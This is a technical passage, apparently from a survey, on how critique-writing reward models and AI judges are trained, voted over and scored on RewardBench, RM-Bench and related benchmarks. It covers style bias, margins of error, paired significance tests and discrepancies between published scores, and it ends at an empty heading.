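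The reward is 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output that breaks the two-turn format. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group without format errors, rewards of 0 and −10 have the same effect as +1 and −1. The effective difference from RM-R1 is therefore the format penalty. Jiao and colleagues found that without this penalty, the model learned to skip the reasoning and print only the answer.

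Removing the second pass lowered accuracy, as did keeping it but leaving out the selected criteria. Adding third and fourth passes also lowered accuracy, perhaps because repeated checking leads the model to report errors that are not there.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

When a judge picks between only two answers, a correct verdict is weak evidence of a good critique, because the judge can be right by chance. A reward based on the verdict then reinforces whatever the judge wrote beforehand. *EnGRICH* addresses this with a second model, MetaCritic, used only in training.

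MetaCritic first learns from human critiques, which cover 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. For each pair, it lists the key points that a sound critique should make. It then compares the judge's critique with the list and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with these three labels, the critique's quality is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If it had also omitted the point it got wrong, it would score 6 / 8 = 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission.

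The judge's reward is then

reward = 1 + λq for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong verdict, −1 for a broken format

where λ is the weight on critique quality. A good critique earns nothing extra if the verdict is wrong. Otherwise, the judge could collect reward for plausible critiques that lead to the wrong answer.

MetaCritic also helps when every verdict in a group is wrong and GRPO has no difference to learn from. The judge receives one of its failed critiques and the list of missing and incorrect points, but not the correct verdict, and tries again. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the failed one in the group.

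The *EnGRICH* experiments also measure how often correct verdicts come with unreliable critiques. GPT-5.5 compared each critique with a human one and counted it as unreliable if it agreed with no more than half of the human critique's core argument. For a judge built on Gemma 3 12B, 25.8% of correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques when training left out the reward for critique quality, compared with 17.1% when training included it.

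### Voting over several critiques

Voting uses the differences between a model's critiques of the same answers. How a developer combines the results depends on what the model outputs.

| Model | Output of one run | Usual way to combine runs |
|---|---|---|
| CLoud | A score for one answer | Average |
| GenRM-CoT | A probability of "Yes" for one answer | Average, over 32 runs by default |
| DeepSeek-GRM | A whole-number score for each answer | Sum |
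| Pairwise judges such as RM-R1 | The letter of the better answer | Majority |

Suppose a model like DeepSeek-GRM writes three critiques of answers A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Critique | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | B |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | A |
| Sum | 24 | 21 | A |

A developer who stops after one critique picks B. Across all three critiques, A has the higher total (24 to 21) and the higher average (8 to 7), and it wins a majority vote two to one.

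Summing the scores and taking a majority vote can produce different winners. If three critiques scored A and B 7/8, 7/8 and 9/4, B would win the vote by two to one, but A would win the sum by 23 to 20 because its single five-point lead outweighs B's two one-point leads. Summing therefore helps when the large lead reflects a serious error in B, but hurts when the error described in the critique does not exist. The reinforcement learning reward does not calibrate leads, so a larger lead is not necessarily more reliable.

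Liu and colleagues prefer sums because a majority vote ignores how far apart the scores are and requires every critique to favor one answer, even when the answers are nearly equal. Sums also make ties less likely, since one critique allows only ten possible scores, while three allow any total from 3 to 30.

In the paper's example, three critiques score two JavaScript functions for a number sequence, only one of which is correct. The first critique wrongly finds a mistake in both functions and gives each an 8. The other two find the real error, giving the correct function 9 and 10 and the faulty one 5 and 7. The first critique alone would have left a tie, but the three scores add up to 27 for the correct function and 20 for the faulty one.

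DeepSeek-GRM can also filter its critiques before adding up their scores. A second model, called the meta RM, scores each critique by how likely its ratings are to rank the best answer first. By default, the system keeps the higher-scoring half and sums only those ratings. The meta RM is a scalar model trained on right and wrong judgments, including DeepSeek-GRM's own. In the JavaScript example, it gave the mistaken critique −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7. Without the mistaken critique, the ratings sum to 19 and 12.

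A filter can also make the result worse. In the invented example, removing critique 1 would widen A's lead to 17–13, but removing critique 2 would tie the answers at 15.

Voting helps only if the model usually reaches the right verdict on a given pair. Suppose each critique has a 60% chance of picking the better answer. A majority of three is then right 65% of the time, and a majority of 31 about 87% of the time. If each critique has only a 40% chance, the figures fall to 35% and about 13%. More votes make the verdict depend less on chance, but they also make it more likely to be wrong on pairs the model usually misjudges.

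Generating 32 critiques takes more computation than generating one, because the model writes 32 times as much text. A developer can generate them in parallel to limit the extra waiting time, but the total work stays the same.

### Why a scalar model gains nothing from repetition

A single-score or attribute model calculates its score without sampling, so the same prompt and answer produce the same number each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. If the model scores A at 2.1 and B at 2.4, averaging 32 runs still gives 2.1 and 2.4, and B still wins. A developer could get varied scores to average by training several scalar models, but that requires more than running one model repeatedly.

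The direct version of GenRM has the same limitation, because it calculates the probability of "Yes" without writing anything first. A critique model's sampling temperature controls how random its text is. If the developer sets it to zero, the critique model has the limitation too, because it always picks the most probable next token and so writes the same critique every time. Ankner and colleagues use a temperature of 0.5 for voting, as do Liu and colleagues.

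CLoud falls between the two cases. Its critiques vary from run to run, but the score comes from a reward head that may respond only weakly to changes in wording. When Liu and colleagues trained their own version of CLoud, its scores varied little even when the critiques changed a lot, so there was little for averaging to improve.

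## What the test suites ask and how they score

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores 92.0% on RewardBench and 69.5% on RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024). The two suites use different pairs of answers and may also count the results differently.

### RewardBench

RewardBench's four main sections contain 2,985 pairs.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or with a high GPT-4 rating | From a weaker model, or with a low rating |
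| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Usually fluent, but misses the instruction |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code or a reference maths solution | Code with a bug or a wrong maths solution |

Many of the Chat pairs are easy. In 100 of them, the chosen answer comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Chat Hard is more difficult. Of its 456 pairs, 319 come from the adversarial part of LLMBar, an earlier test for AI judges, where the rejected answer often responds well to a slightly different instruction. The maths pairs compare reference solutions with model-written ones, so a reward model might pick the right one from style alone. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the Reasoning section may contain such clues.

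One pair in the Chat section passed a manual check even though both its answers are wrong. The prompt gives a paragraph about the Amazon and asks how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear. The chosen answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the rejected answer gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times, so the chosen answer is only slightly closer. A critique model that counts correctly may give both answers the lowest score and get no credit for the tie.

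The overall score averages the section scores, so each pair in a smaller section counts more. Chat's 358 pairs together count as much as Reasoning's 1,431. Within Reasoning, the 447 maths pairs together count as much as the 984 code pairs. One Chat pair therefore counts 5.5 times as much as one code pair.

### RM-Bench and its style matrix

When a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one the rejected answer, a reward model can often pick the chosen answer by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues therefore took both answers from GPT-4o in most of RM-Bench. For chat, they used a long prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and human annotators checked both versions. For code and maths, they sampled several answers to each problem and used unit tests or known solutions to find a right one and a wrong one. For harmful requests,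 the rejected answers come from an uncensored Llama model instead, so differences in style may remain.

Each answer has three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The suite compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. They form a three-by-three matrix with three accuracy figures:

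- **Easy accuracy** covers the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal accuracy** covers the three in which both answers have the same style.
- **Hard accuracy** covers the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat in a sealed box that is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The first wrong answer differs only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". The second makes the same error and adds a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the three answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19, so the longer wrong answer scored highest.

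The table extends this example to a full matrix. The scores 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 are real. The other three are invented, on the assumption that length and formatting add the same amount to the scores of right and wrong answers.

| | Wrong, concise (4.47) | Wrong, detailed (4.66) | Wrong, Markdown (4.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise (4.48)** | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) | Loss (hard) |
| **Right, detailed (4.67)** | Win (easy) | Win (normal) | Loss (hard) |
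| **Right, Markdown (4.81)** | Win (easy) | Win (easy) | Win (normal) |

This model scores 100% on easy and normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 67%. It can detect the error, but style affects its score more. A model that ignored content and always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, for an average of 50%.

A model that prefers short, plain answers can also get high hard accuracy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scores 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, so the two figures need to be read together. Normal comparisons do not fully remove the effect of length, because in the chat section the detailed plain-text answers average 406 tokens when wrong and 351 when right.

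### Votes, machine labels and checkable answers

*A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts with different definitions of a correct judgment. PPE Preference contains 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A reward model is right if it agrees with the voter. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts with 32 sampled answers each, and every answer has a label that a program can verify. Testers can also use these answers to measure how well a reward model picks the best of many.

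RMB uses prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that RMB uses a language model to label which answers are better. Accuracy on RMB therefore measures agreement with that model's labels.

JudgeBench, a 2024 suite for AI judges, covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. Each pair contains one objectively right and one objectively wrong answer from the same model, so a judge cannot find the right answer by recognising a stronger model's style.

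The same score can mean different things on different test suites. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on older sets of human preferences to between 60% and 70%. A score of 65% on PPE Preference may be close to a similar limit, but on JudgeBench it means that the judge preferred the wrong answer in about a third of the pairs.

### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model succeeds on a prompt only if it ranks the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

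| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaks a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | Complies with a request it should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Answers a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Not among the several correct answers |

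Scores on this suite are lower partly because the reward model must rank the right answer above three wrong ones. If a model ranked the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time and the three comparisons were independent, it would get all three right only about 73% of the time (0.9³). But all three comparisons use the same score for the right answer, so correct rankings tend to occur together and the actual rate is usually somewhat higher.

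The Ties domain contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Its score combines two tests. The first checks whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the second checks whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose red gets 9, green gets 8, and the wrong answer brown gets 5. Both tests pass, because the gap is 3 and the spread is 1. If green gets 6 instead, the order is still right, but the gap shrinks to 1 and the spread grows to 3, so the second test fails.

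Malik and colleagues average the scores for the six domains without weighting them by domain size. They also found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on, which is one reason to include answers from many models, as the suite does with 20.

### Scores from different kinds of model

RM-Bench and RewardBench both count a tie as incorrect. Suppose a judge that gives whole-number scores ranks 80% of pairs correctly, ties on 10% and gets 10% wrong. Its accuracy is 80% under this rule, but would be 85% if a tie earned half a point. RewardBench 2 gives half a point for a two-way tie for first place, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie.

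The original RewardBench seems to have given half points too, despite its stated rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro's published score on one group of 46 pairs is 79.3%, which corresponds to 36.5 wins, since 36 wins would give 78.3% and 37 would give 80.4%. The half point could come from a tie or an unreadable verdict.

A pairwise judge's accuracy can depend on how the suite orders the answers. Suppose a judge gets 80% of pairs right in either order and always picks the first answer on the other 20%. It scores 100% if the better answer always comes first, about 90% if the order is shuffled, and 80% if the suite runs each pair in both orders and requires the right verdict both times. JudgeBench tests pairwise judges in both orders and does not count contradictory verdicts as correct. The choice of rule doesn't affect a pointwise scalar model, which scores each answer separately.

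A judge that reads both cat answers side by side can use the one word that differs to locate the error, while a pointwise model, which reads one answer at a time, has to find it without that clue. Side-by-side accuracy is still useful to a developer who will always have two answers to compare, but it overstates how well the judge would rate a single answer.

RewardBench 2 mixes the two tasks within one ranking. Malik and colleagues asked generative judges both to rate each answer separately and to pick the best of all four, then reported whichever result was better. They did this because nobody has settled on the best way to prompt such judges, but reporting the better result also gives generative models two attempts at the test, while scalar models get one.

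**Unreadable verdicts.** A critique may reach its length limit before giving a verdict, or it may name no winner. Suppose a judge gets 850 of 1,000 pairs right and gives no readable verdict on 30. It scores 85.0% if those 30 count as wrong, 86.5% if each earns half a point, and 87.6% if they are left out. Commercial models may also return no verdict on some of the Safety prompts because their providers' safety filters block those prompts.

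### RM-Bench's rule for attribute models

An attribute model gives each answer several ratings, so a tester has to decide how to compare answers. Liu and colleagues write that they determine accuracy for these models by "element-wise comparison of the reward vectors", that is, one attribute at a time, but this could be done in several ways. In the earlier apples example, the correct answer had ratings of 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, and the wrong answer had 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1.

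| Possible rule | Result for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| It must score higher on every attribute | Loss, because two attributes tie |
| It earns the share of attributes on which it scores higher | 60% |
| It must score higher on more attributes than it scores lower | Win, 3 to 0 |
| NVIDIA's weighted sum | Win, 6.14 to 2.10 |

The first rule would penalise accurate ratings. In hard comparisons the wrong answer is usually longer, so a good attribute model should give it the higher verbosity rating, which Liu and colleagues describe as the ideal behaviour. Under this rule, the correct answer would then lose the whole comparison because of its lower verbosity rating. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's published hard accuracy of 56.1% would therefore be very unlikely. This figure is not enough to tell which of the other rules Liu and colleagues used, and only the weighted sum matches NVIDIA's recommended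 way of getting a single score.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes RM-Bench scores for another attribute model, listed as "steerlm-70b". It gets 51.2% on safety, while every other scalar model in the table gets at least 85.5%. Xue and colleagues do not explain the low score. The model may be poor at judging safety, but a mistake in combining its ratings could also produce a score this close to chance.

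Their table also lists models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) as "GenRMs" (generative reward models). DPO trains a language model directly on preference pairs, and a tester can then score an answer by how much this training raised its probability. This method involves no critique, so these results don't measure the value of writing one.

### How much a score could vary by chance

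A test suite is a sample of the pairs that its builders could have collected, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

ArmoRM scored 76.8% on the 456 Chat Hard pairs. The standard error is √(0.768 × 0.232 / 456) = 0.0198, or about 2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 72.9% to 80.7%. The table compares this with other tests. Only the first two accuracies are ArmoRM's published results, and the others are round numbers for illustration.

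| Test | Items | Accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 | 76.8% | ±3.9 points |
| Smaller group within Chat Hard | 47 | 66.0% | ±13.5 points |
| RM-Bench chat, one cell of the matrix | 129 | 70% | ±7.9 points |
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 160 | 40% | ±7.6 points |
| PPE Preference | 16,038 | 65% | ±0.7 points |

ArmoRM's average over RewardBench's four main sections has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and Chat Hard contributes nearly two-thirds of the variance. Lambert and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that results should vary little between runs. This explanation addresses variation between runs on the same pairs, but not variation from the choice of pairs. PPE Preference has a small margin of error because its sample is large, but sample size does not correct any bias in the voters' choices.

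The margin of error for RM-Bench needs more care because each prompt produces nine comparisons that are not independent. All nine involve the same question and the same error, so a reward model that confuses superposition with entanglement may get several of them wrong. Treating all 1,161 comparisons from the 129 chat prompts as independent would reduce the margin at 70% accuracy from 7.9 points to 2.6. It is better to average the nine results for each prompt, then calculate the margin from how much the 129 averages vary. The result cannot be much above 7.9 points, but it may be well above 2.6. Liu and colleagues give the number of chat prompts as 129 in one place and 183 in another. With 183 prompts, the 7.9-point margin would be 6.6.

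### Why two models need a paired test

Suppose model A gets 350 of the 456 Chat Hard pairs right and model B gets 368, a gap of 3.9 points. Their 95% intervals overlap. If the models had been tested on separate samples, the gap would have a standard error of 2.7 points, which is too large to rule out chance.

But both models judged the same pairs. Some pairs are easy for both and some are hard for both, and these tell us nothing about which model is better. Only the pairs on which one model is right and the other is wrong contribute to the gap. McNemar's test uses just those pairs. If B alone is right on b pairs and A alone is right on a pairs, it calculates

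(b − a)² / (b + a)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The same gap of 18 pairs can lead to different conclusions:

| Pairs on which the models differ | Only B right | Only A right | Test result | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 10.8 | Yes |
| 120 | 69 | 51 | 2.7 | No |

In the first case, B wins four out of five disagreements, which would rarely happen by chance. In the second, the models disagree often and B wins only slightly more than half of the disagreements. Two versions of the same model, such as one trained with critiques and one without, may well resemble the first case, so a paired test can detect a difference that separate intervals would not show.

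Published percentages alone are not enough to run McNemar's test, because they do not show which pairs each model got right. Lambert and colleagues released the scores for individual answers, so other researchers can run the test on the models in their paper. For RM-Bench, the comparison should use each prompt's average over its nine results. A critique model's verdicts also vary between runs, so a tester should average several runs on each item before comparing the model with another. McNemar's test needs a right or wrong result for each item, so these averages need a different paired method, such as calculating the difference between the two models on each prompt and measuring how much those differences vary.

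## Published scores, by benchmark and by type of task

ArmoRM, an attribute model with 8 billion parameters, scores 90.4% on RewardBench. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model four times its size, scores 90.9%. On RM-Bench, ArmoRM scores 67.7% and the reasoning model scores 83.9%, so the gap between them is 16.2 points, compared with 0.5 on RewardBench.

### Nine models on three suites

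The table covers three attribute models, five critique models and one single-score model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B. INF-ORM is included for reference because it has the highest RewardBench score of any model Chen and colleagues list. "RM-R1 Instruct" refers to the versions built on Qwen-2.5 models, and "RM-R1 Distilled" to those built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

| Model | Kind | Year | Size | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Source |
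|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Attribute | 2024 | 8B | 90.4 | 67.7 | 64.6 | Chen and colleagues |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Attribute | 2024 | 340B | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | RM-Bench: Liu and colleagues; others: Chen and colleagues |
| SteerLM-RM-70B | Attribute | 2024 | 70B | 88.8 | 52.5 | 58.2 | RM-Bench: Liu and colleagues; others: Chen and colleagues |
| INF-ORM | Single-score | 2024 | 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | Chen and colleagues |
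| DeepSeek-GRM | Critique | 2025 | 27B | 86.0 | 72.7 | 69.0 | RM-Bench: Jiao and colleagues; others: Chen and colleagues |
| RM-R1 Instruct | Reasoning | 2025 | 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | Chen and colleagues |
| RM-R1 Distilled | Reasoning | 2025 | 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | Chen and colleagues |
| Branch-and-rethink | Reasoning | 2025 | 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | Jiao and colleagues |
| Branch-and-rethink | Reasoning | 2025 | 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | Jiao and colleagues |

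Few of these figures have been independently confirmed. The developers of RM-R1 and branch-and-rethink tested their own models. Chen and colleagues ran other models where the weights were available, and otherwise copied published scores. They took the two DeepSeek-GRM figures from DeepSeek's report. Their RM-Bench results for Nemotron and SteerLM match the original RM-Bench paper in every column, so they probably copied these too.

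On RewardBench, the different kinds of model are interspersed in the ranking. INF-ORM leads by three points, Nemotron is level with the larger branch-and-rethink model, and DeepSeek-GRM comes last. The half-point difference between ArmoRM and RM-R1 Distilled is well within the margin of error for a test of this size. On RM-Bench, every critique model in the table beats every scalar model. DeepSeek-GRM scores 1.8 points higher than INF-ORM, reversing their order on RewardBench.

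The models rank in a third order on RMB. Branch-and-rethink 14B and RM-R1 Instruct lead, but Nemotron (69.9) and RM-R1 Distilled (69.8) are nearly tied. RMB has 37 scenarios that test helpfulness and 12 that test harmlessness, and each part includes pairs and longer lists of answers from which the model must pick the best. ArmoRM is slightly ahead of RM-R1 Distilled on helpfulness, with 78.7% against 78.2% on pairs and 63.6% against 62.0% on lists. It is far behind on harmlessness, with 66.3% against 77.1% on pairs and 49.7% against 61.8% on lists. ArmoRM's lower overall score on RMB therefore comes entirely from harmlessness, even though the two models are within about half a point of each other on RewardBench's Safety section.

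### Size does not explain the RM-Bench lead

A 7B critique model is a fairer comparison for the 8B ArmoRM than a 32B one. The 7B version of RM-R1 Instruct scores 85.2 on RewardBench, 70.2 on RM-Bench and 66.4 on RMB. It trails ArmoRM by 5.2 points on RewardBench and leads by only 2.5 on RM-Bench and 1.8 on RMB, so the case for critiques looks weak at this size.

Branch-and-rethink 8B is as small as ArmoRM but scores 17.3 points higher on RM-Bench. Nemotron has more than 40 times ArmoRM's parameters but scores only 1.8 points higher than ArmoRM, so parameter count cannot account for the 17.3-point gap. The base model might, since branch-and-rethink starts from Qwen3, a 2025 model, while ArmoRM starts from Llama 3. Experiments that hold the base model fixed are needed to separate its effect from the effect of writing critiques.

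The critique models also take much longer. Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two H100 graphics processors. INF-ORM took 0.25 seconds per judgment, RM-R1 Instruct 32B took 10.3, and the two branch-and-rethink models took 9.5 and 15.9. The slower of those two, a 14B model, took about 64 times as long as INF-ORM, a scalar model five times its size. The team did not time an attribute model, but its speed would be similar to INF-ORM's, since it also reads each answer once and generates no text.

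### Maths and code make up most of the gap

The next table breaks RM-Bench down by task and by style. In "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer looks more elaborate.

| Model | Maths | Code | Chat | Safety | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 57.5 | 53.1 | 67.8 | 92.4 | 49.8 | 71.0 | 82.2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.8 | 59.4 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| INF-ORM (single-score) | 65.6 | 56.8 | 66.3 | 94.8 | 44.8 | 76.1 | 91.8 |
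| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 59.2 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 91.1 | 57.0 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| RM-R1 Instruct 7B | 67.0 | 54.6 | 66.6 | 92.6 | 59.7 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| RM-R1 Distilled 7B | 83.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 | 75.9 |
| RM-R1 Distilled 32B | 91.8 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 95.4 | 76.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink 14B | 92.6 | 79.8 | 77.3 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 88.1 | 92.0 |

RM-Bench's overall score is the unweighted average of its four task scores, so a lead on one task adds a quarter of its size to the overall lead. RM-R1 Distilled 32B leads Nemotron by 32.0 points in maths, 14.7 in code, 7.9 in safety and 3.0 in chat. Maths and code together account for about 81% of its overall lead over Nemotron and about 85% of its lead over ArmoRM. The 3.0-point lead in chat may well be due to chance, because RM-Bench has fewer than 200 chat prompts.

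RewardBench shows no such gap. In its Reasoning section, which also consists of maths and code, ArmoRM scores 97.3 and RM-R1 Distilled 32B scores 96.8. Both benchmarks take their code problems from the HumanEvalPack dataset and their maths problems from the MATH dataset, so the problems don't explain the difference. The answers do vary between the benchmarks. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong solution, and ArmoRM's accuracy on maths and code is about 40 points lower than in RewardBench.

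Comparing ArmoRM with its single-score backbone, FsfairX, gives another reason to distrust the RewardBench figure. ArmoRM scores 10.9 points higher than FsfairX in RewardBench's Reasoning category, but on RM-Bench it scores 5.7 points lower in maths and 1.7 points lower in code. ArmoRM's training beyond its backbone probably did not teach it to recognise wrong solutions in general.

The critique models differ among themselves too, and the differences suggest that maths accuracy depends more on a model's ability to solve problems than on critique-writing as such. DeepSeek-GRM writes critiques and gets 59.2% in maths, no better than Nemotron. RM-R1 Instruct 7B gets 67.0%. RM-R1 Distilled 7B, which is the same size but starts from a model trained on long reasoning examples, gets 83.9%, although it does worse than the Instruct version in chat and safety and scores only 55.1 on RMB. (DeepSeek-GRM's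 code score is unusually high next to its maths score, so the source may have swapped the two. At 68.0% in maths it would still be far below the Distilled models.)

### Attribute models and style

RM-R1 Distilled 32B scores 7.3 points higher than ArmoRM on easy comparisons, 14.4 higher on normal ones and 26.9 higher on hard ones, where the wrong answer looks better. Hard comparisons therefore account for over half of the overall gap. ArmoRM's score drops 32.4 points from easy to hard comparisons, compared with 12.8 for RM-R1 Distilled.

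Single-score models are often more sensitive to style than attribute models. INF-ORM loses 47.0 points between easy and hard, and Nemotron loses 24.9. Two attribute models, ArmoRM and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, can be compared with the single-score models they were built from. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B predicts the HelpSteer2 attributes and builds on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
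|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (single-score) | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| ArmoRM, built on it | 82.2 | 71.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (single-score) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, built on it | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |

Both attribute models gain about 6.5 points on hard comparisons and lose 4 to 5 on easy ones. Neither gains on normal comparisons, where style doesn't help identify the better answer. This is consistent with the attribute stage reducing the models' bias toward elaborate answers without making them better at finding errors. The pattern comes from two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in training data as well as output layer.

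### Nemotron's correctness and verbosity ratings

An attribute model allows a more direct test because researchers can look at its ratings before combining them. Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron-4-340B-Reward's correctness rating against its verbosity rating for four groups of RM-Bench answers: right and concise, right and detailed, wrong and concise, and wrong and detailed. In an ideal model, the correctness rating would separate right answers from wrong ones at any length, and the verbosity rating would separate detailed answers from concise ones whether or not they were right.

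The correctness ratings clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety, where the difference is obvious because one answer refuses the request and the other complies. In maths and code, the ratings for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

The ratings of right and wrong answers can overlap on a plot even when a model ranks each pair correctly. Suppose the right and wrong solutions to an easy problem get correctness ratings of 3.6 and 3.4, and those to a difficult problem get 2.6 and 2.4. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the wrong solution to the easy problem outscores the right solution to the difficult one. Nemotron's accuracy on answers in the same style helps show whether the overlap reflects a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75.4% in chat, so the ratings carry useful information there despite the overlap. In maths and code it is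 60.2% and 60.5%, not far above chance, so the overlap there does reflect such a failure.

Nemotron's maths accuracy also falls from 76.2% on easy comparisons to 43.0% on hard ones. This seems to weaken NVIDIA's argument that a separate verbosity rating keeps length out of the other ratings. However, Liu and colleagues compared attribute models one rating at a time, so if a higher verbosity rating counted in an answer's favour, the test itself would have favoured longer answers.

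### SteerLM-RM-70B's 52.5

A score of 52.5 on RM-Bench is barely above guessing. The detailed results point to a problem that the rule for attribute models may contribute to but does not fully explain.

SteerLM-RM-70B's safety score of 51.2 is the most suspicious figure, because the model scores 92.8 on RewardBench's Safety section, which draws on largely the same prompt sets. Nemotron drops only from 91.5 on RewardBench to 87.5, and ArmoRM rises from 90.5 to 92.4.

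SteerLM also reverses the usual effect of style on harmful requests and chat, where it prefers plainer answers. On harmful requests, it ranks the refusal first 74.9% of the time when the refusal is the plainer response, but only 23.8% of the time when it is the more elaborate one. In chat, its accuracy is 68.9% on hard comparisons and 41.4% on easy ones. In maths and code, it prefers elaborate answers, as most reward models do.

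A rule that rewarded verbosity would favour elaborate answers everywhere, but the opposite happened in chat and safety. A heavy penalty on verbosity could produce the preference for plain refusals, but it would not explain why SteerLM gets only 52.8% on harmful requests when both answers have the same style. And Nemotron, tested under the same stated rule, shows the usual pattern in every task.

The testers may also have misread the model's outputs, for instance by mistaking one attribute for another. Or they may have tested a different model, since they list it only as "steerlm-70b", and Chen and colleagues then placed its score beside SteerLM-RM-70B's other scores. In either case, 52.5 should not count as evidence about attribute models. Even with a safety score of 90%, the model would not be competitive, since its average would be 62.2 if nothing else changed.

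### Where published scores disagree

Another published comparison gives ArmoRM 69.2 on RM-Bench instead of 67.7, and INF-ORM 75.4 instead of 70.9. Scalar models return the same score every time, so these differences must come from how the testers ran the models or averaged the results. The original RM-Bench paper tested neither model, so it has no scores to compare with these.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues give the four tasks equal weight. If they weighted every prompt equally instead, safety and maths would count for more, and the averages would be about 69.3 for ArmoRM and 73.9 for INF-ORM. That would account for essentially all of ArmoRM's difference and two-thirds of INF-ORM's. INF-ORM's remaining 1.5 points could come from details such as the prompt format, numerical precision or where long answers are cut off.

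The same change would raise RM-R1 Distilled 32B from 83.9 to 88.2, so mixing the two kinds of average would understate its lead. The choice of average matters most in the middle of the table, where INF-ORM, at 75.4, would overtake DeepSeek-GRM, at 72.7. It would then no longer be true that every critique model beats every scalar model on RM-Bench. RM-R1 32B and branch-and-rethink would still lead.

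Other disagreements are simple slips. The paper by Jiao and colleagues contains several, most of which a reader can resolve with arithmetic.

| Figure | Printed values | Better value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM on RM-Bench | 72.7 and 64.7 | 72.7 | Its four task scores average 72.7; the next row also has 64.7 |
| Branch-and-rethink 14B on RM-Bench | 85.9 and 86.1 | 85.9 | Its easy, normal and hard scores average 85.9 |
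| RM-R1 Distilled 14B on RM-Bench | 81.5 and 83.9 | 81.5 | One table swaps the 14B and 32B rows |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward, average of three suites | 73.9 and 72.3 | 73.9 | Its three scores average 73.9; 72.3 belongs to Eurus-RM-7B |

Chen and colleagues also average scores from two versions of GPT-4o in one row, which gives 77.7. Their summary labels all three scores as the August 2024 version, but their detailed RMB results list the 73.8 under the May 2024 version.

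### Results from 2026

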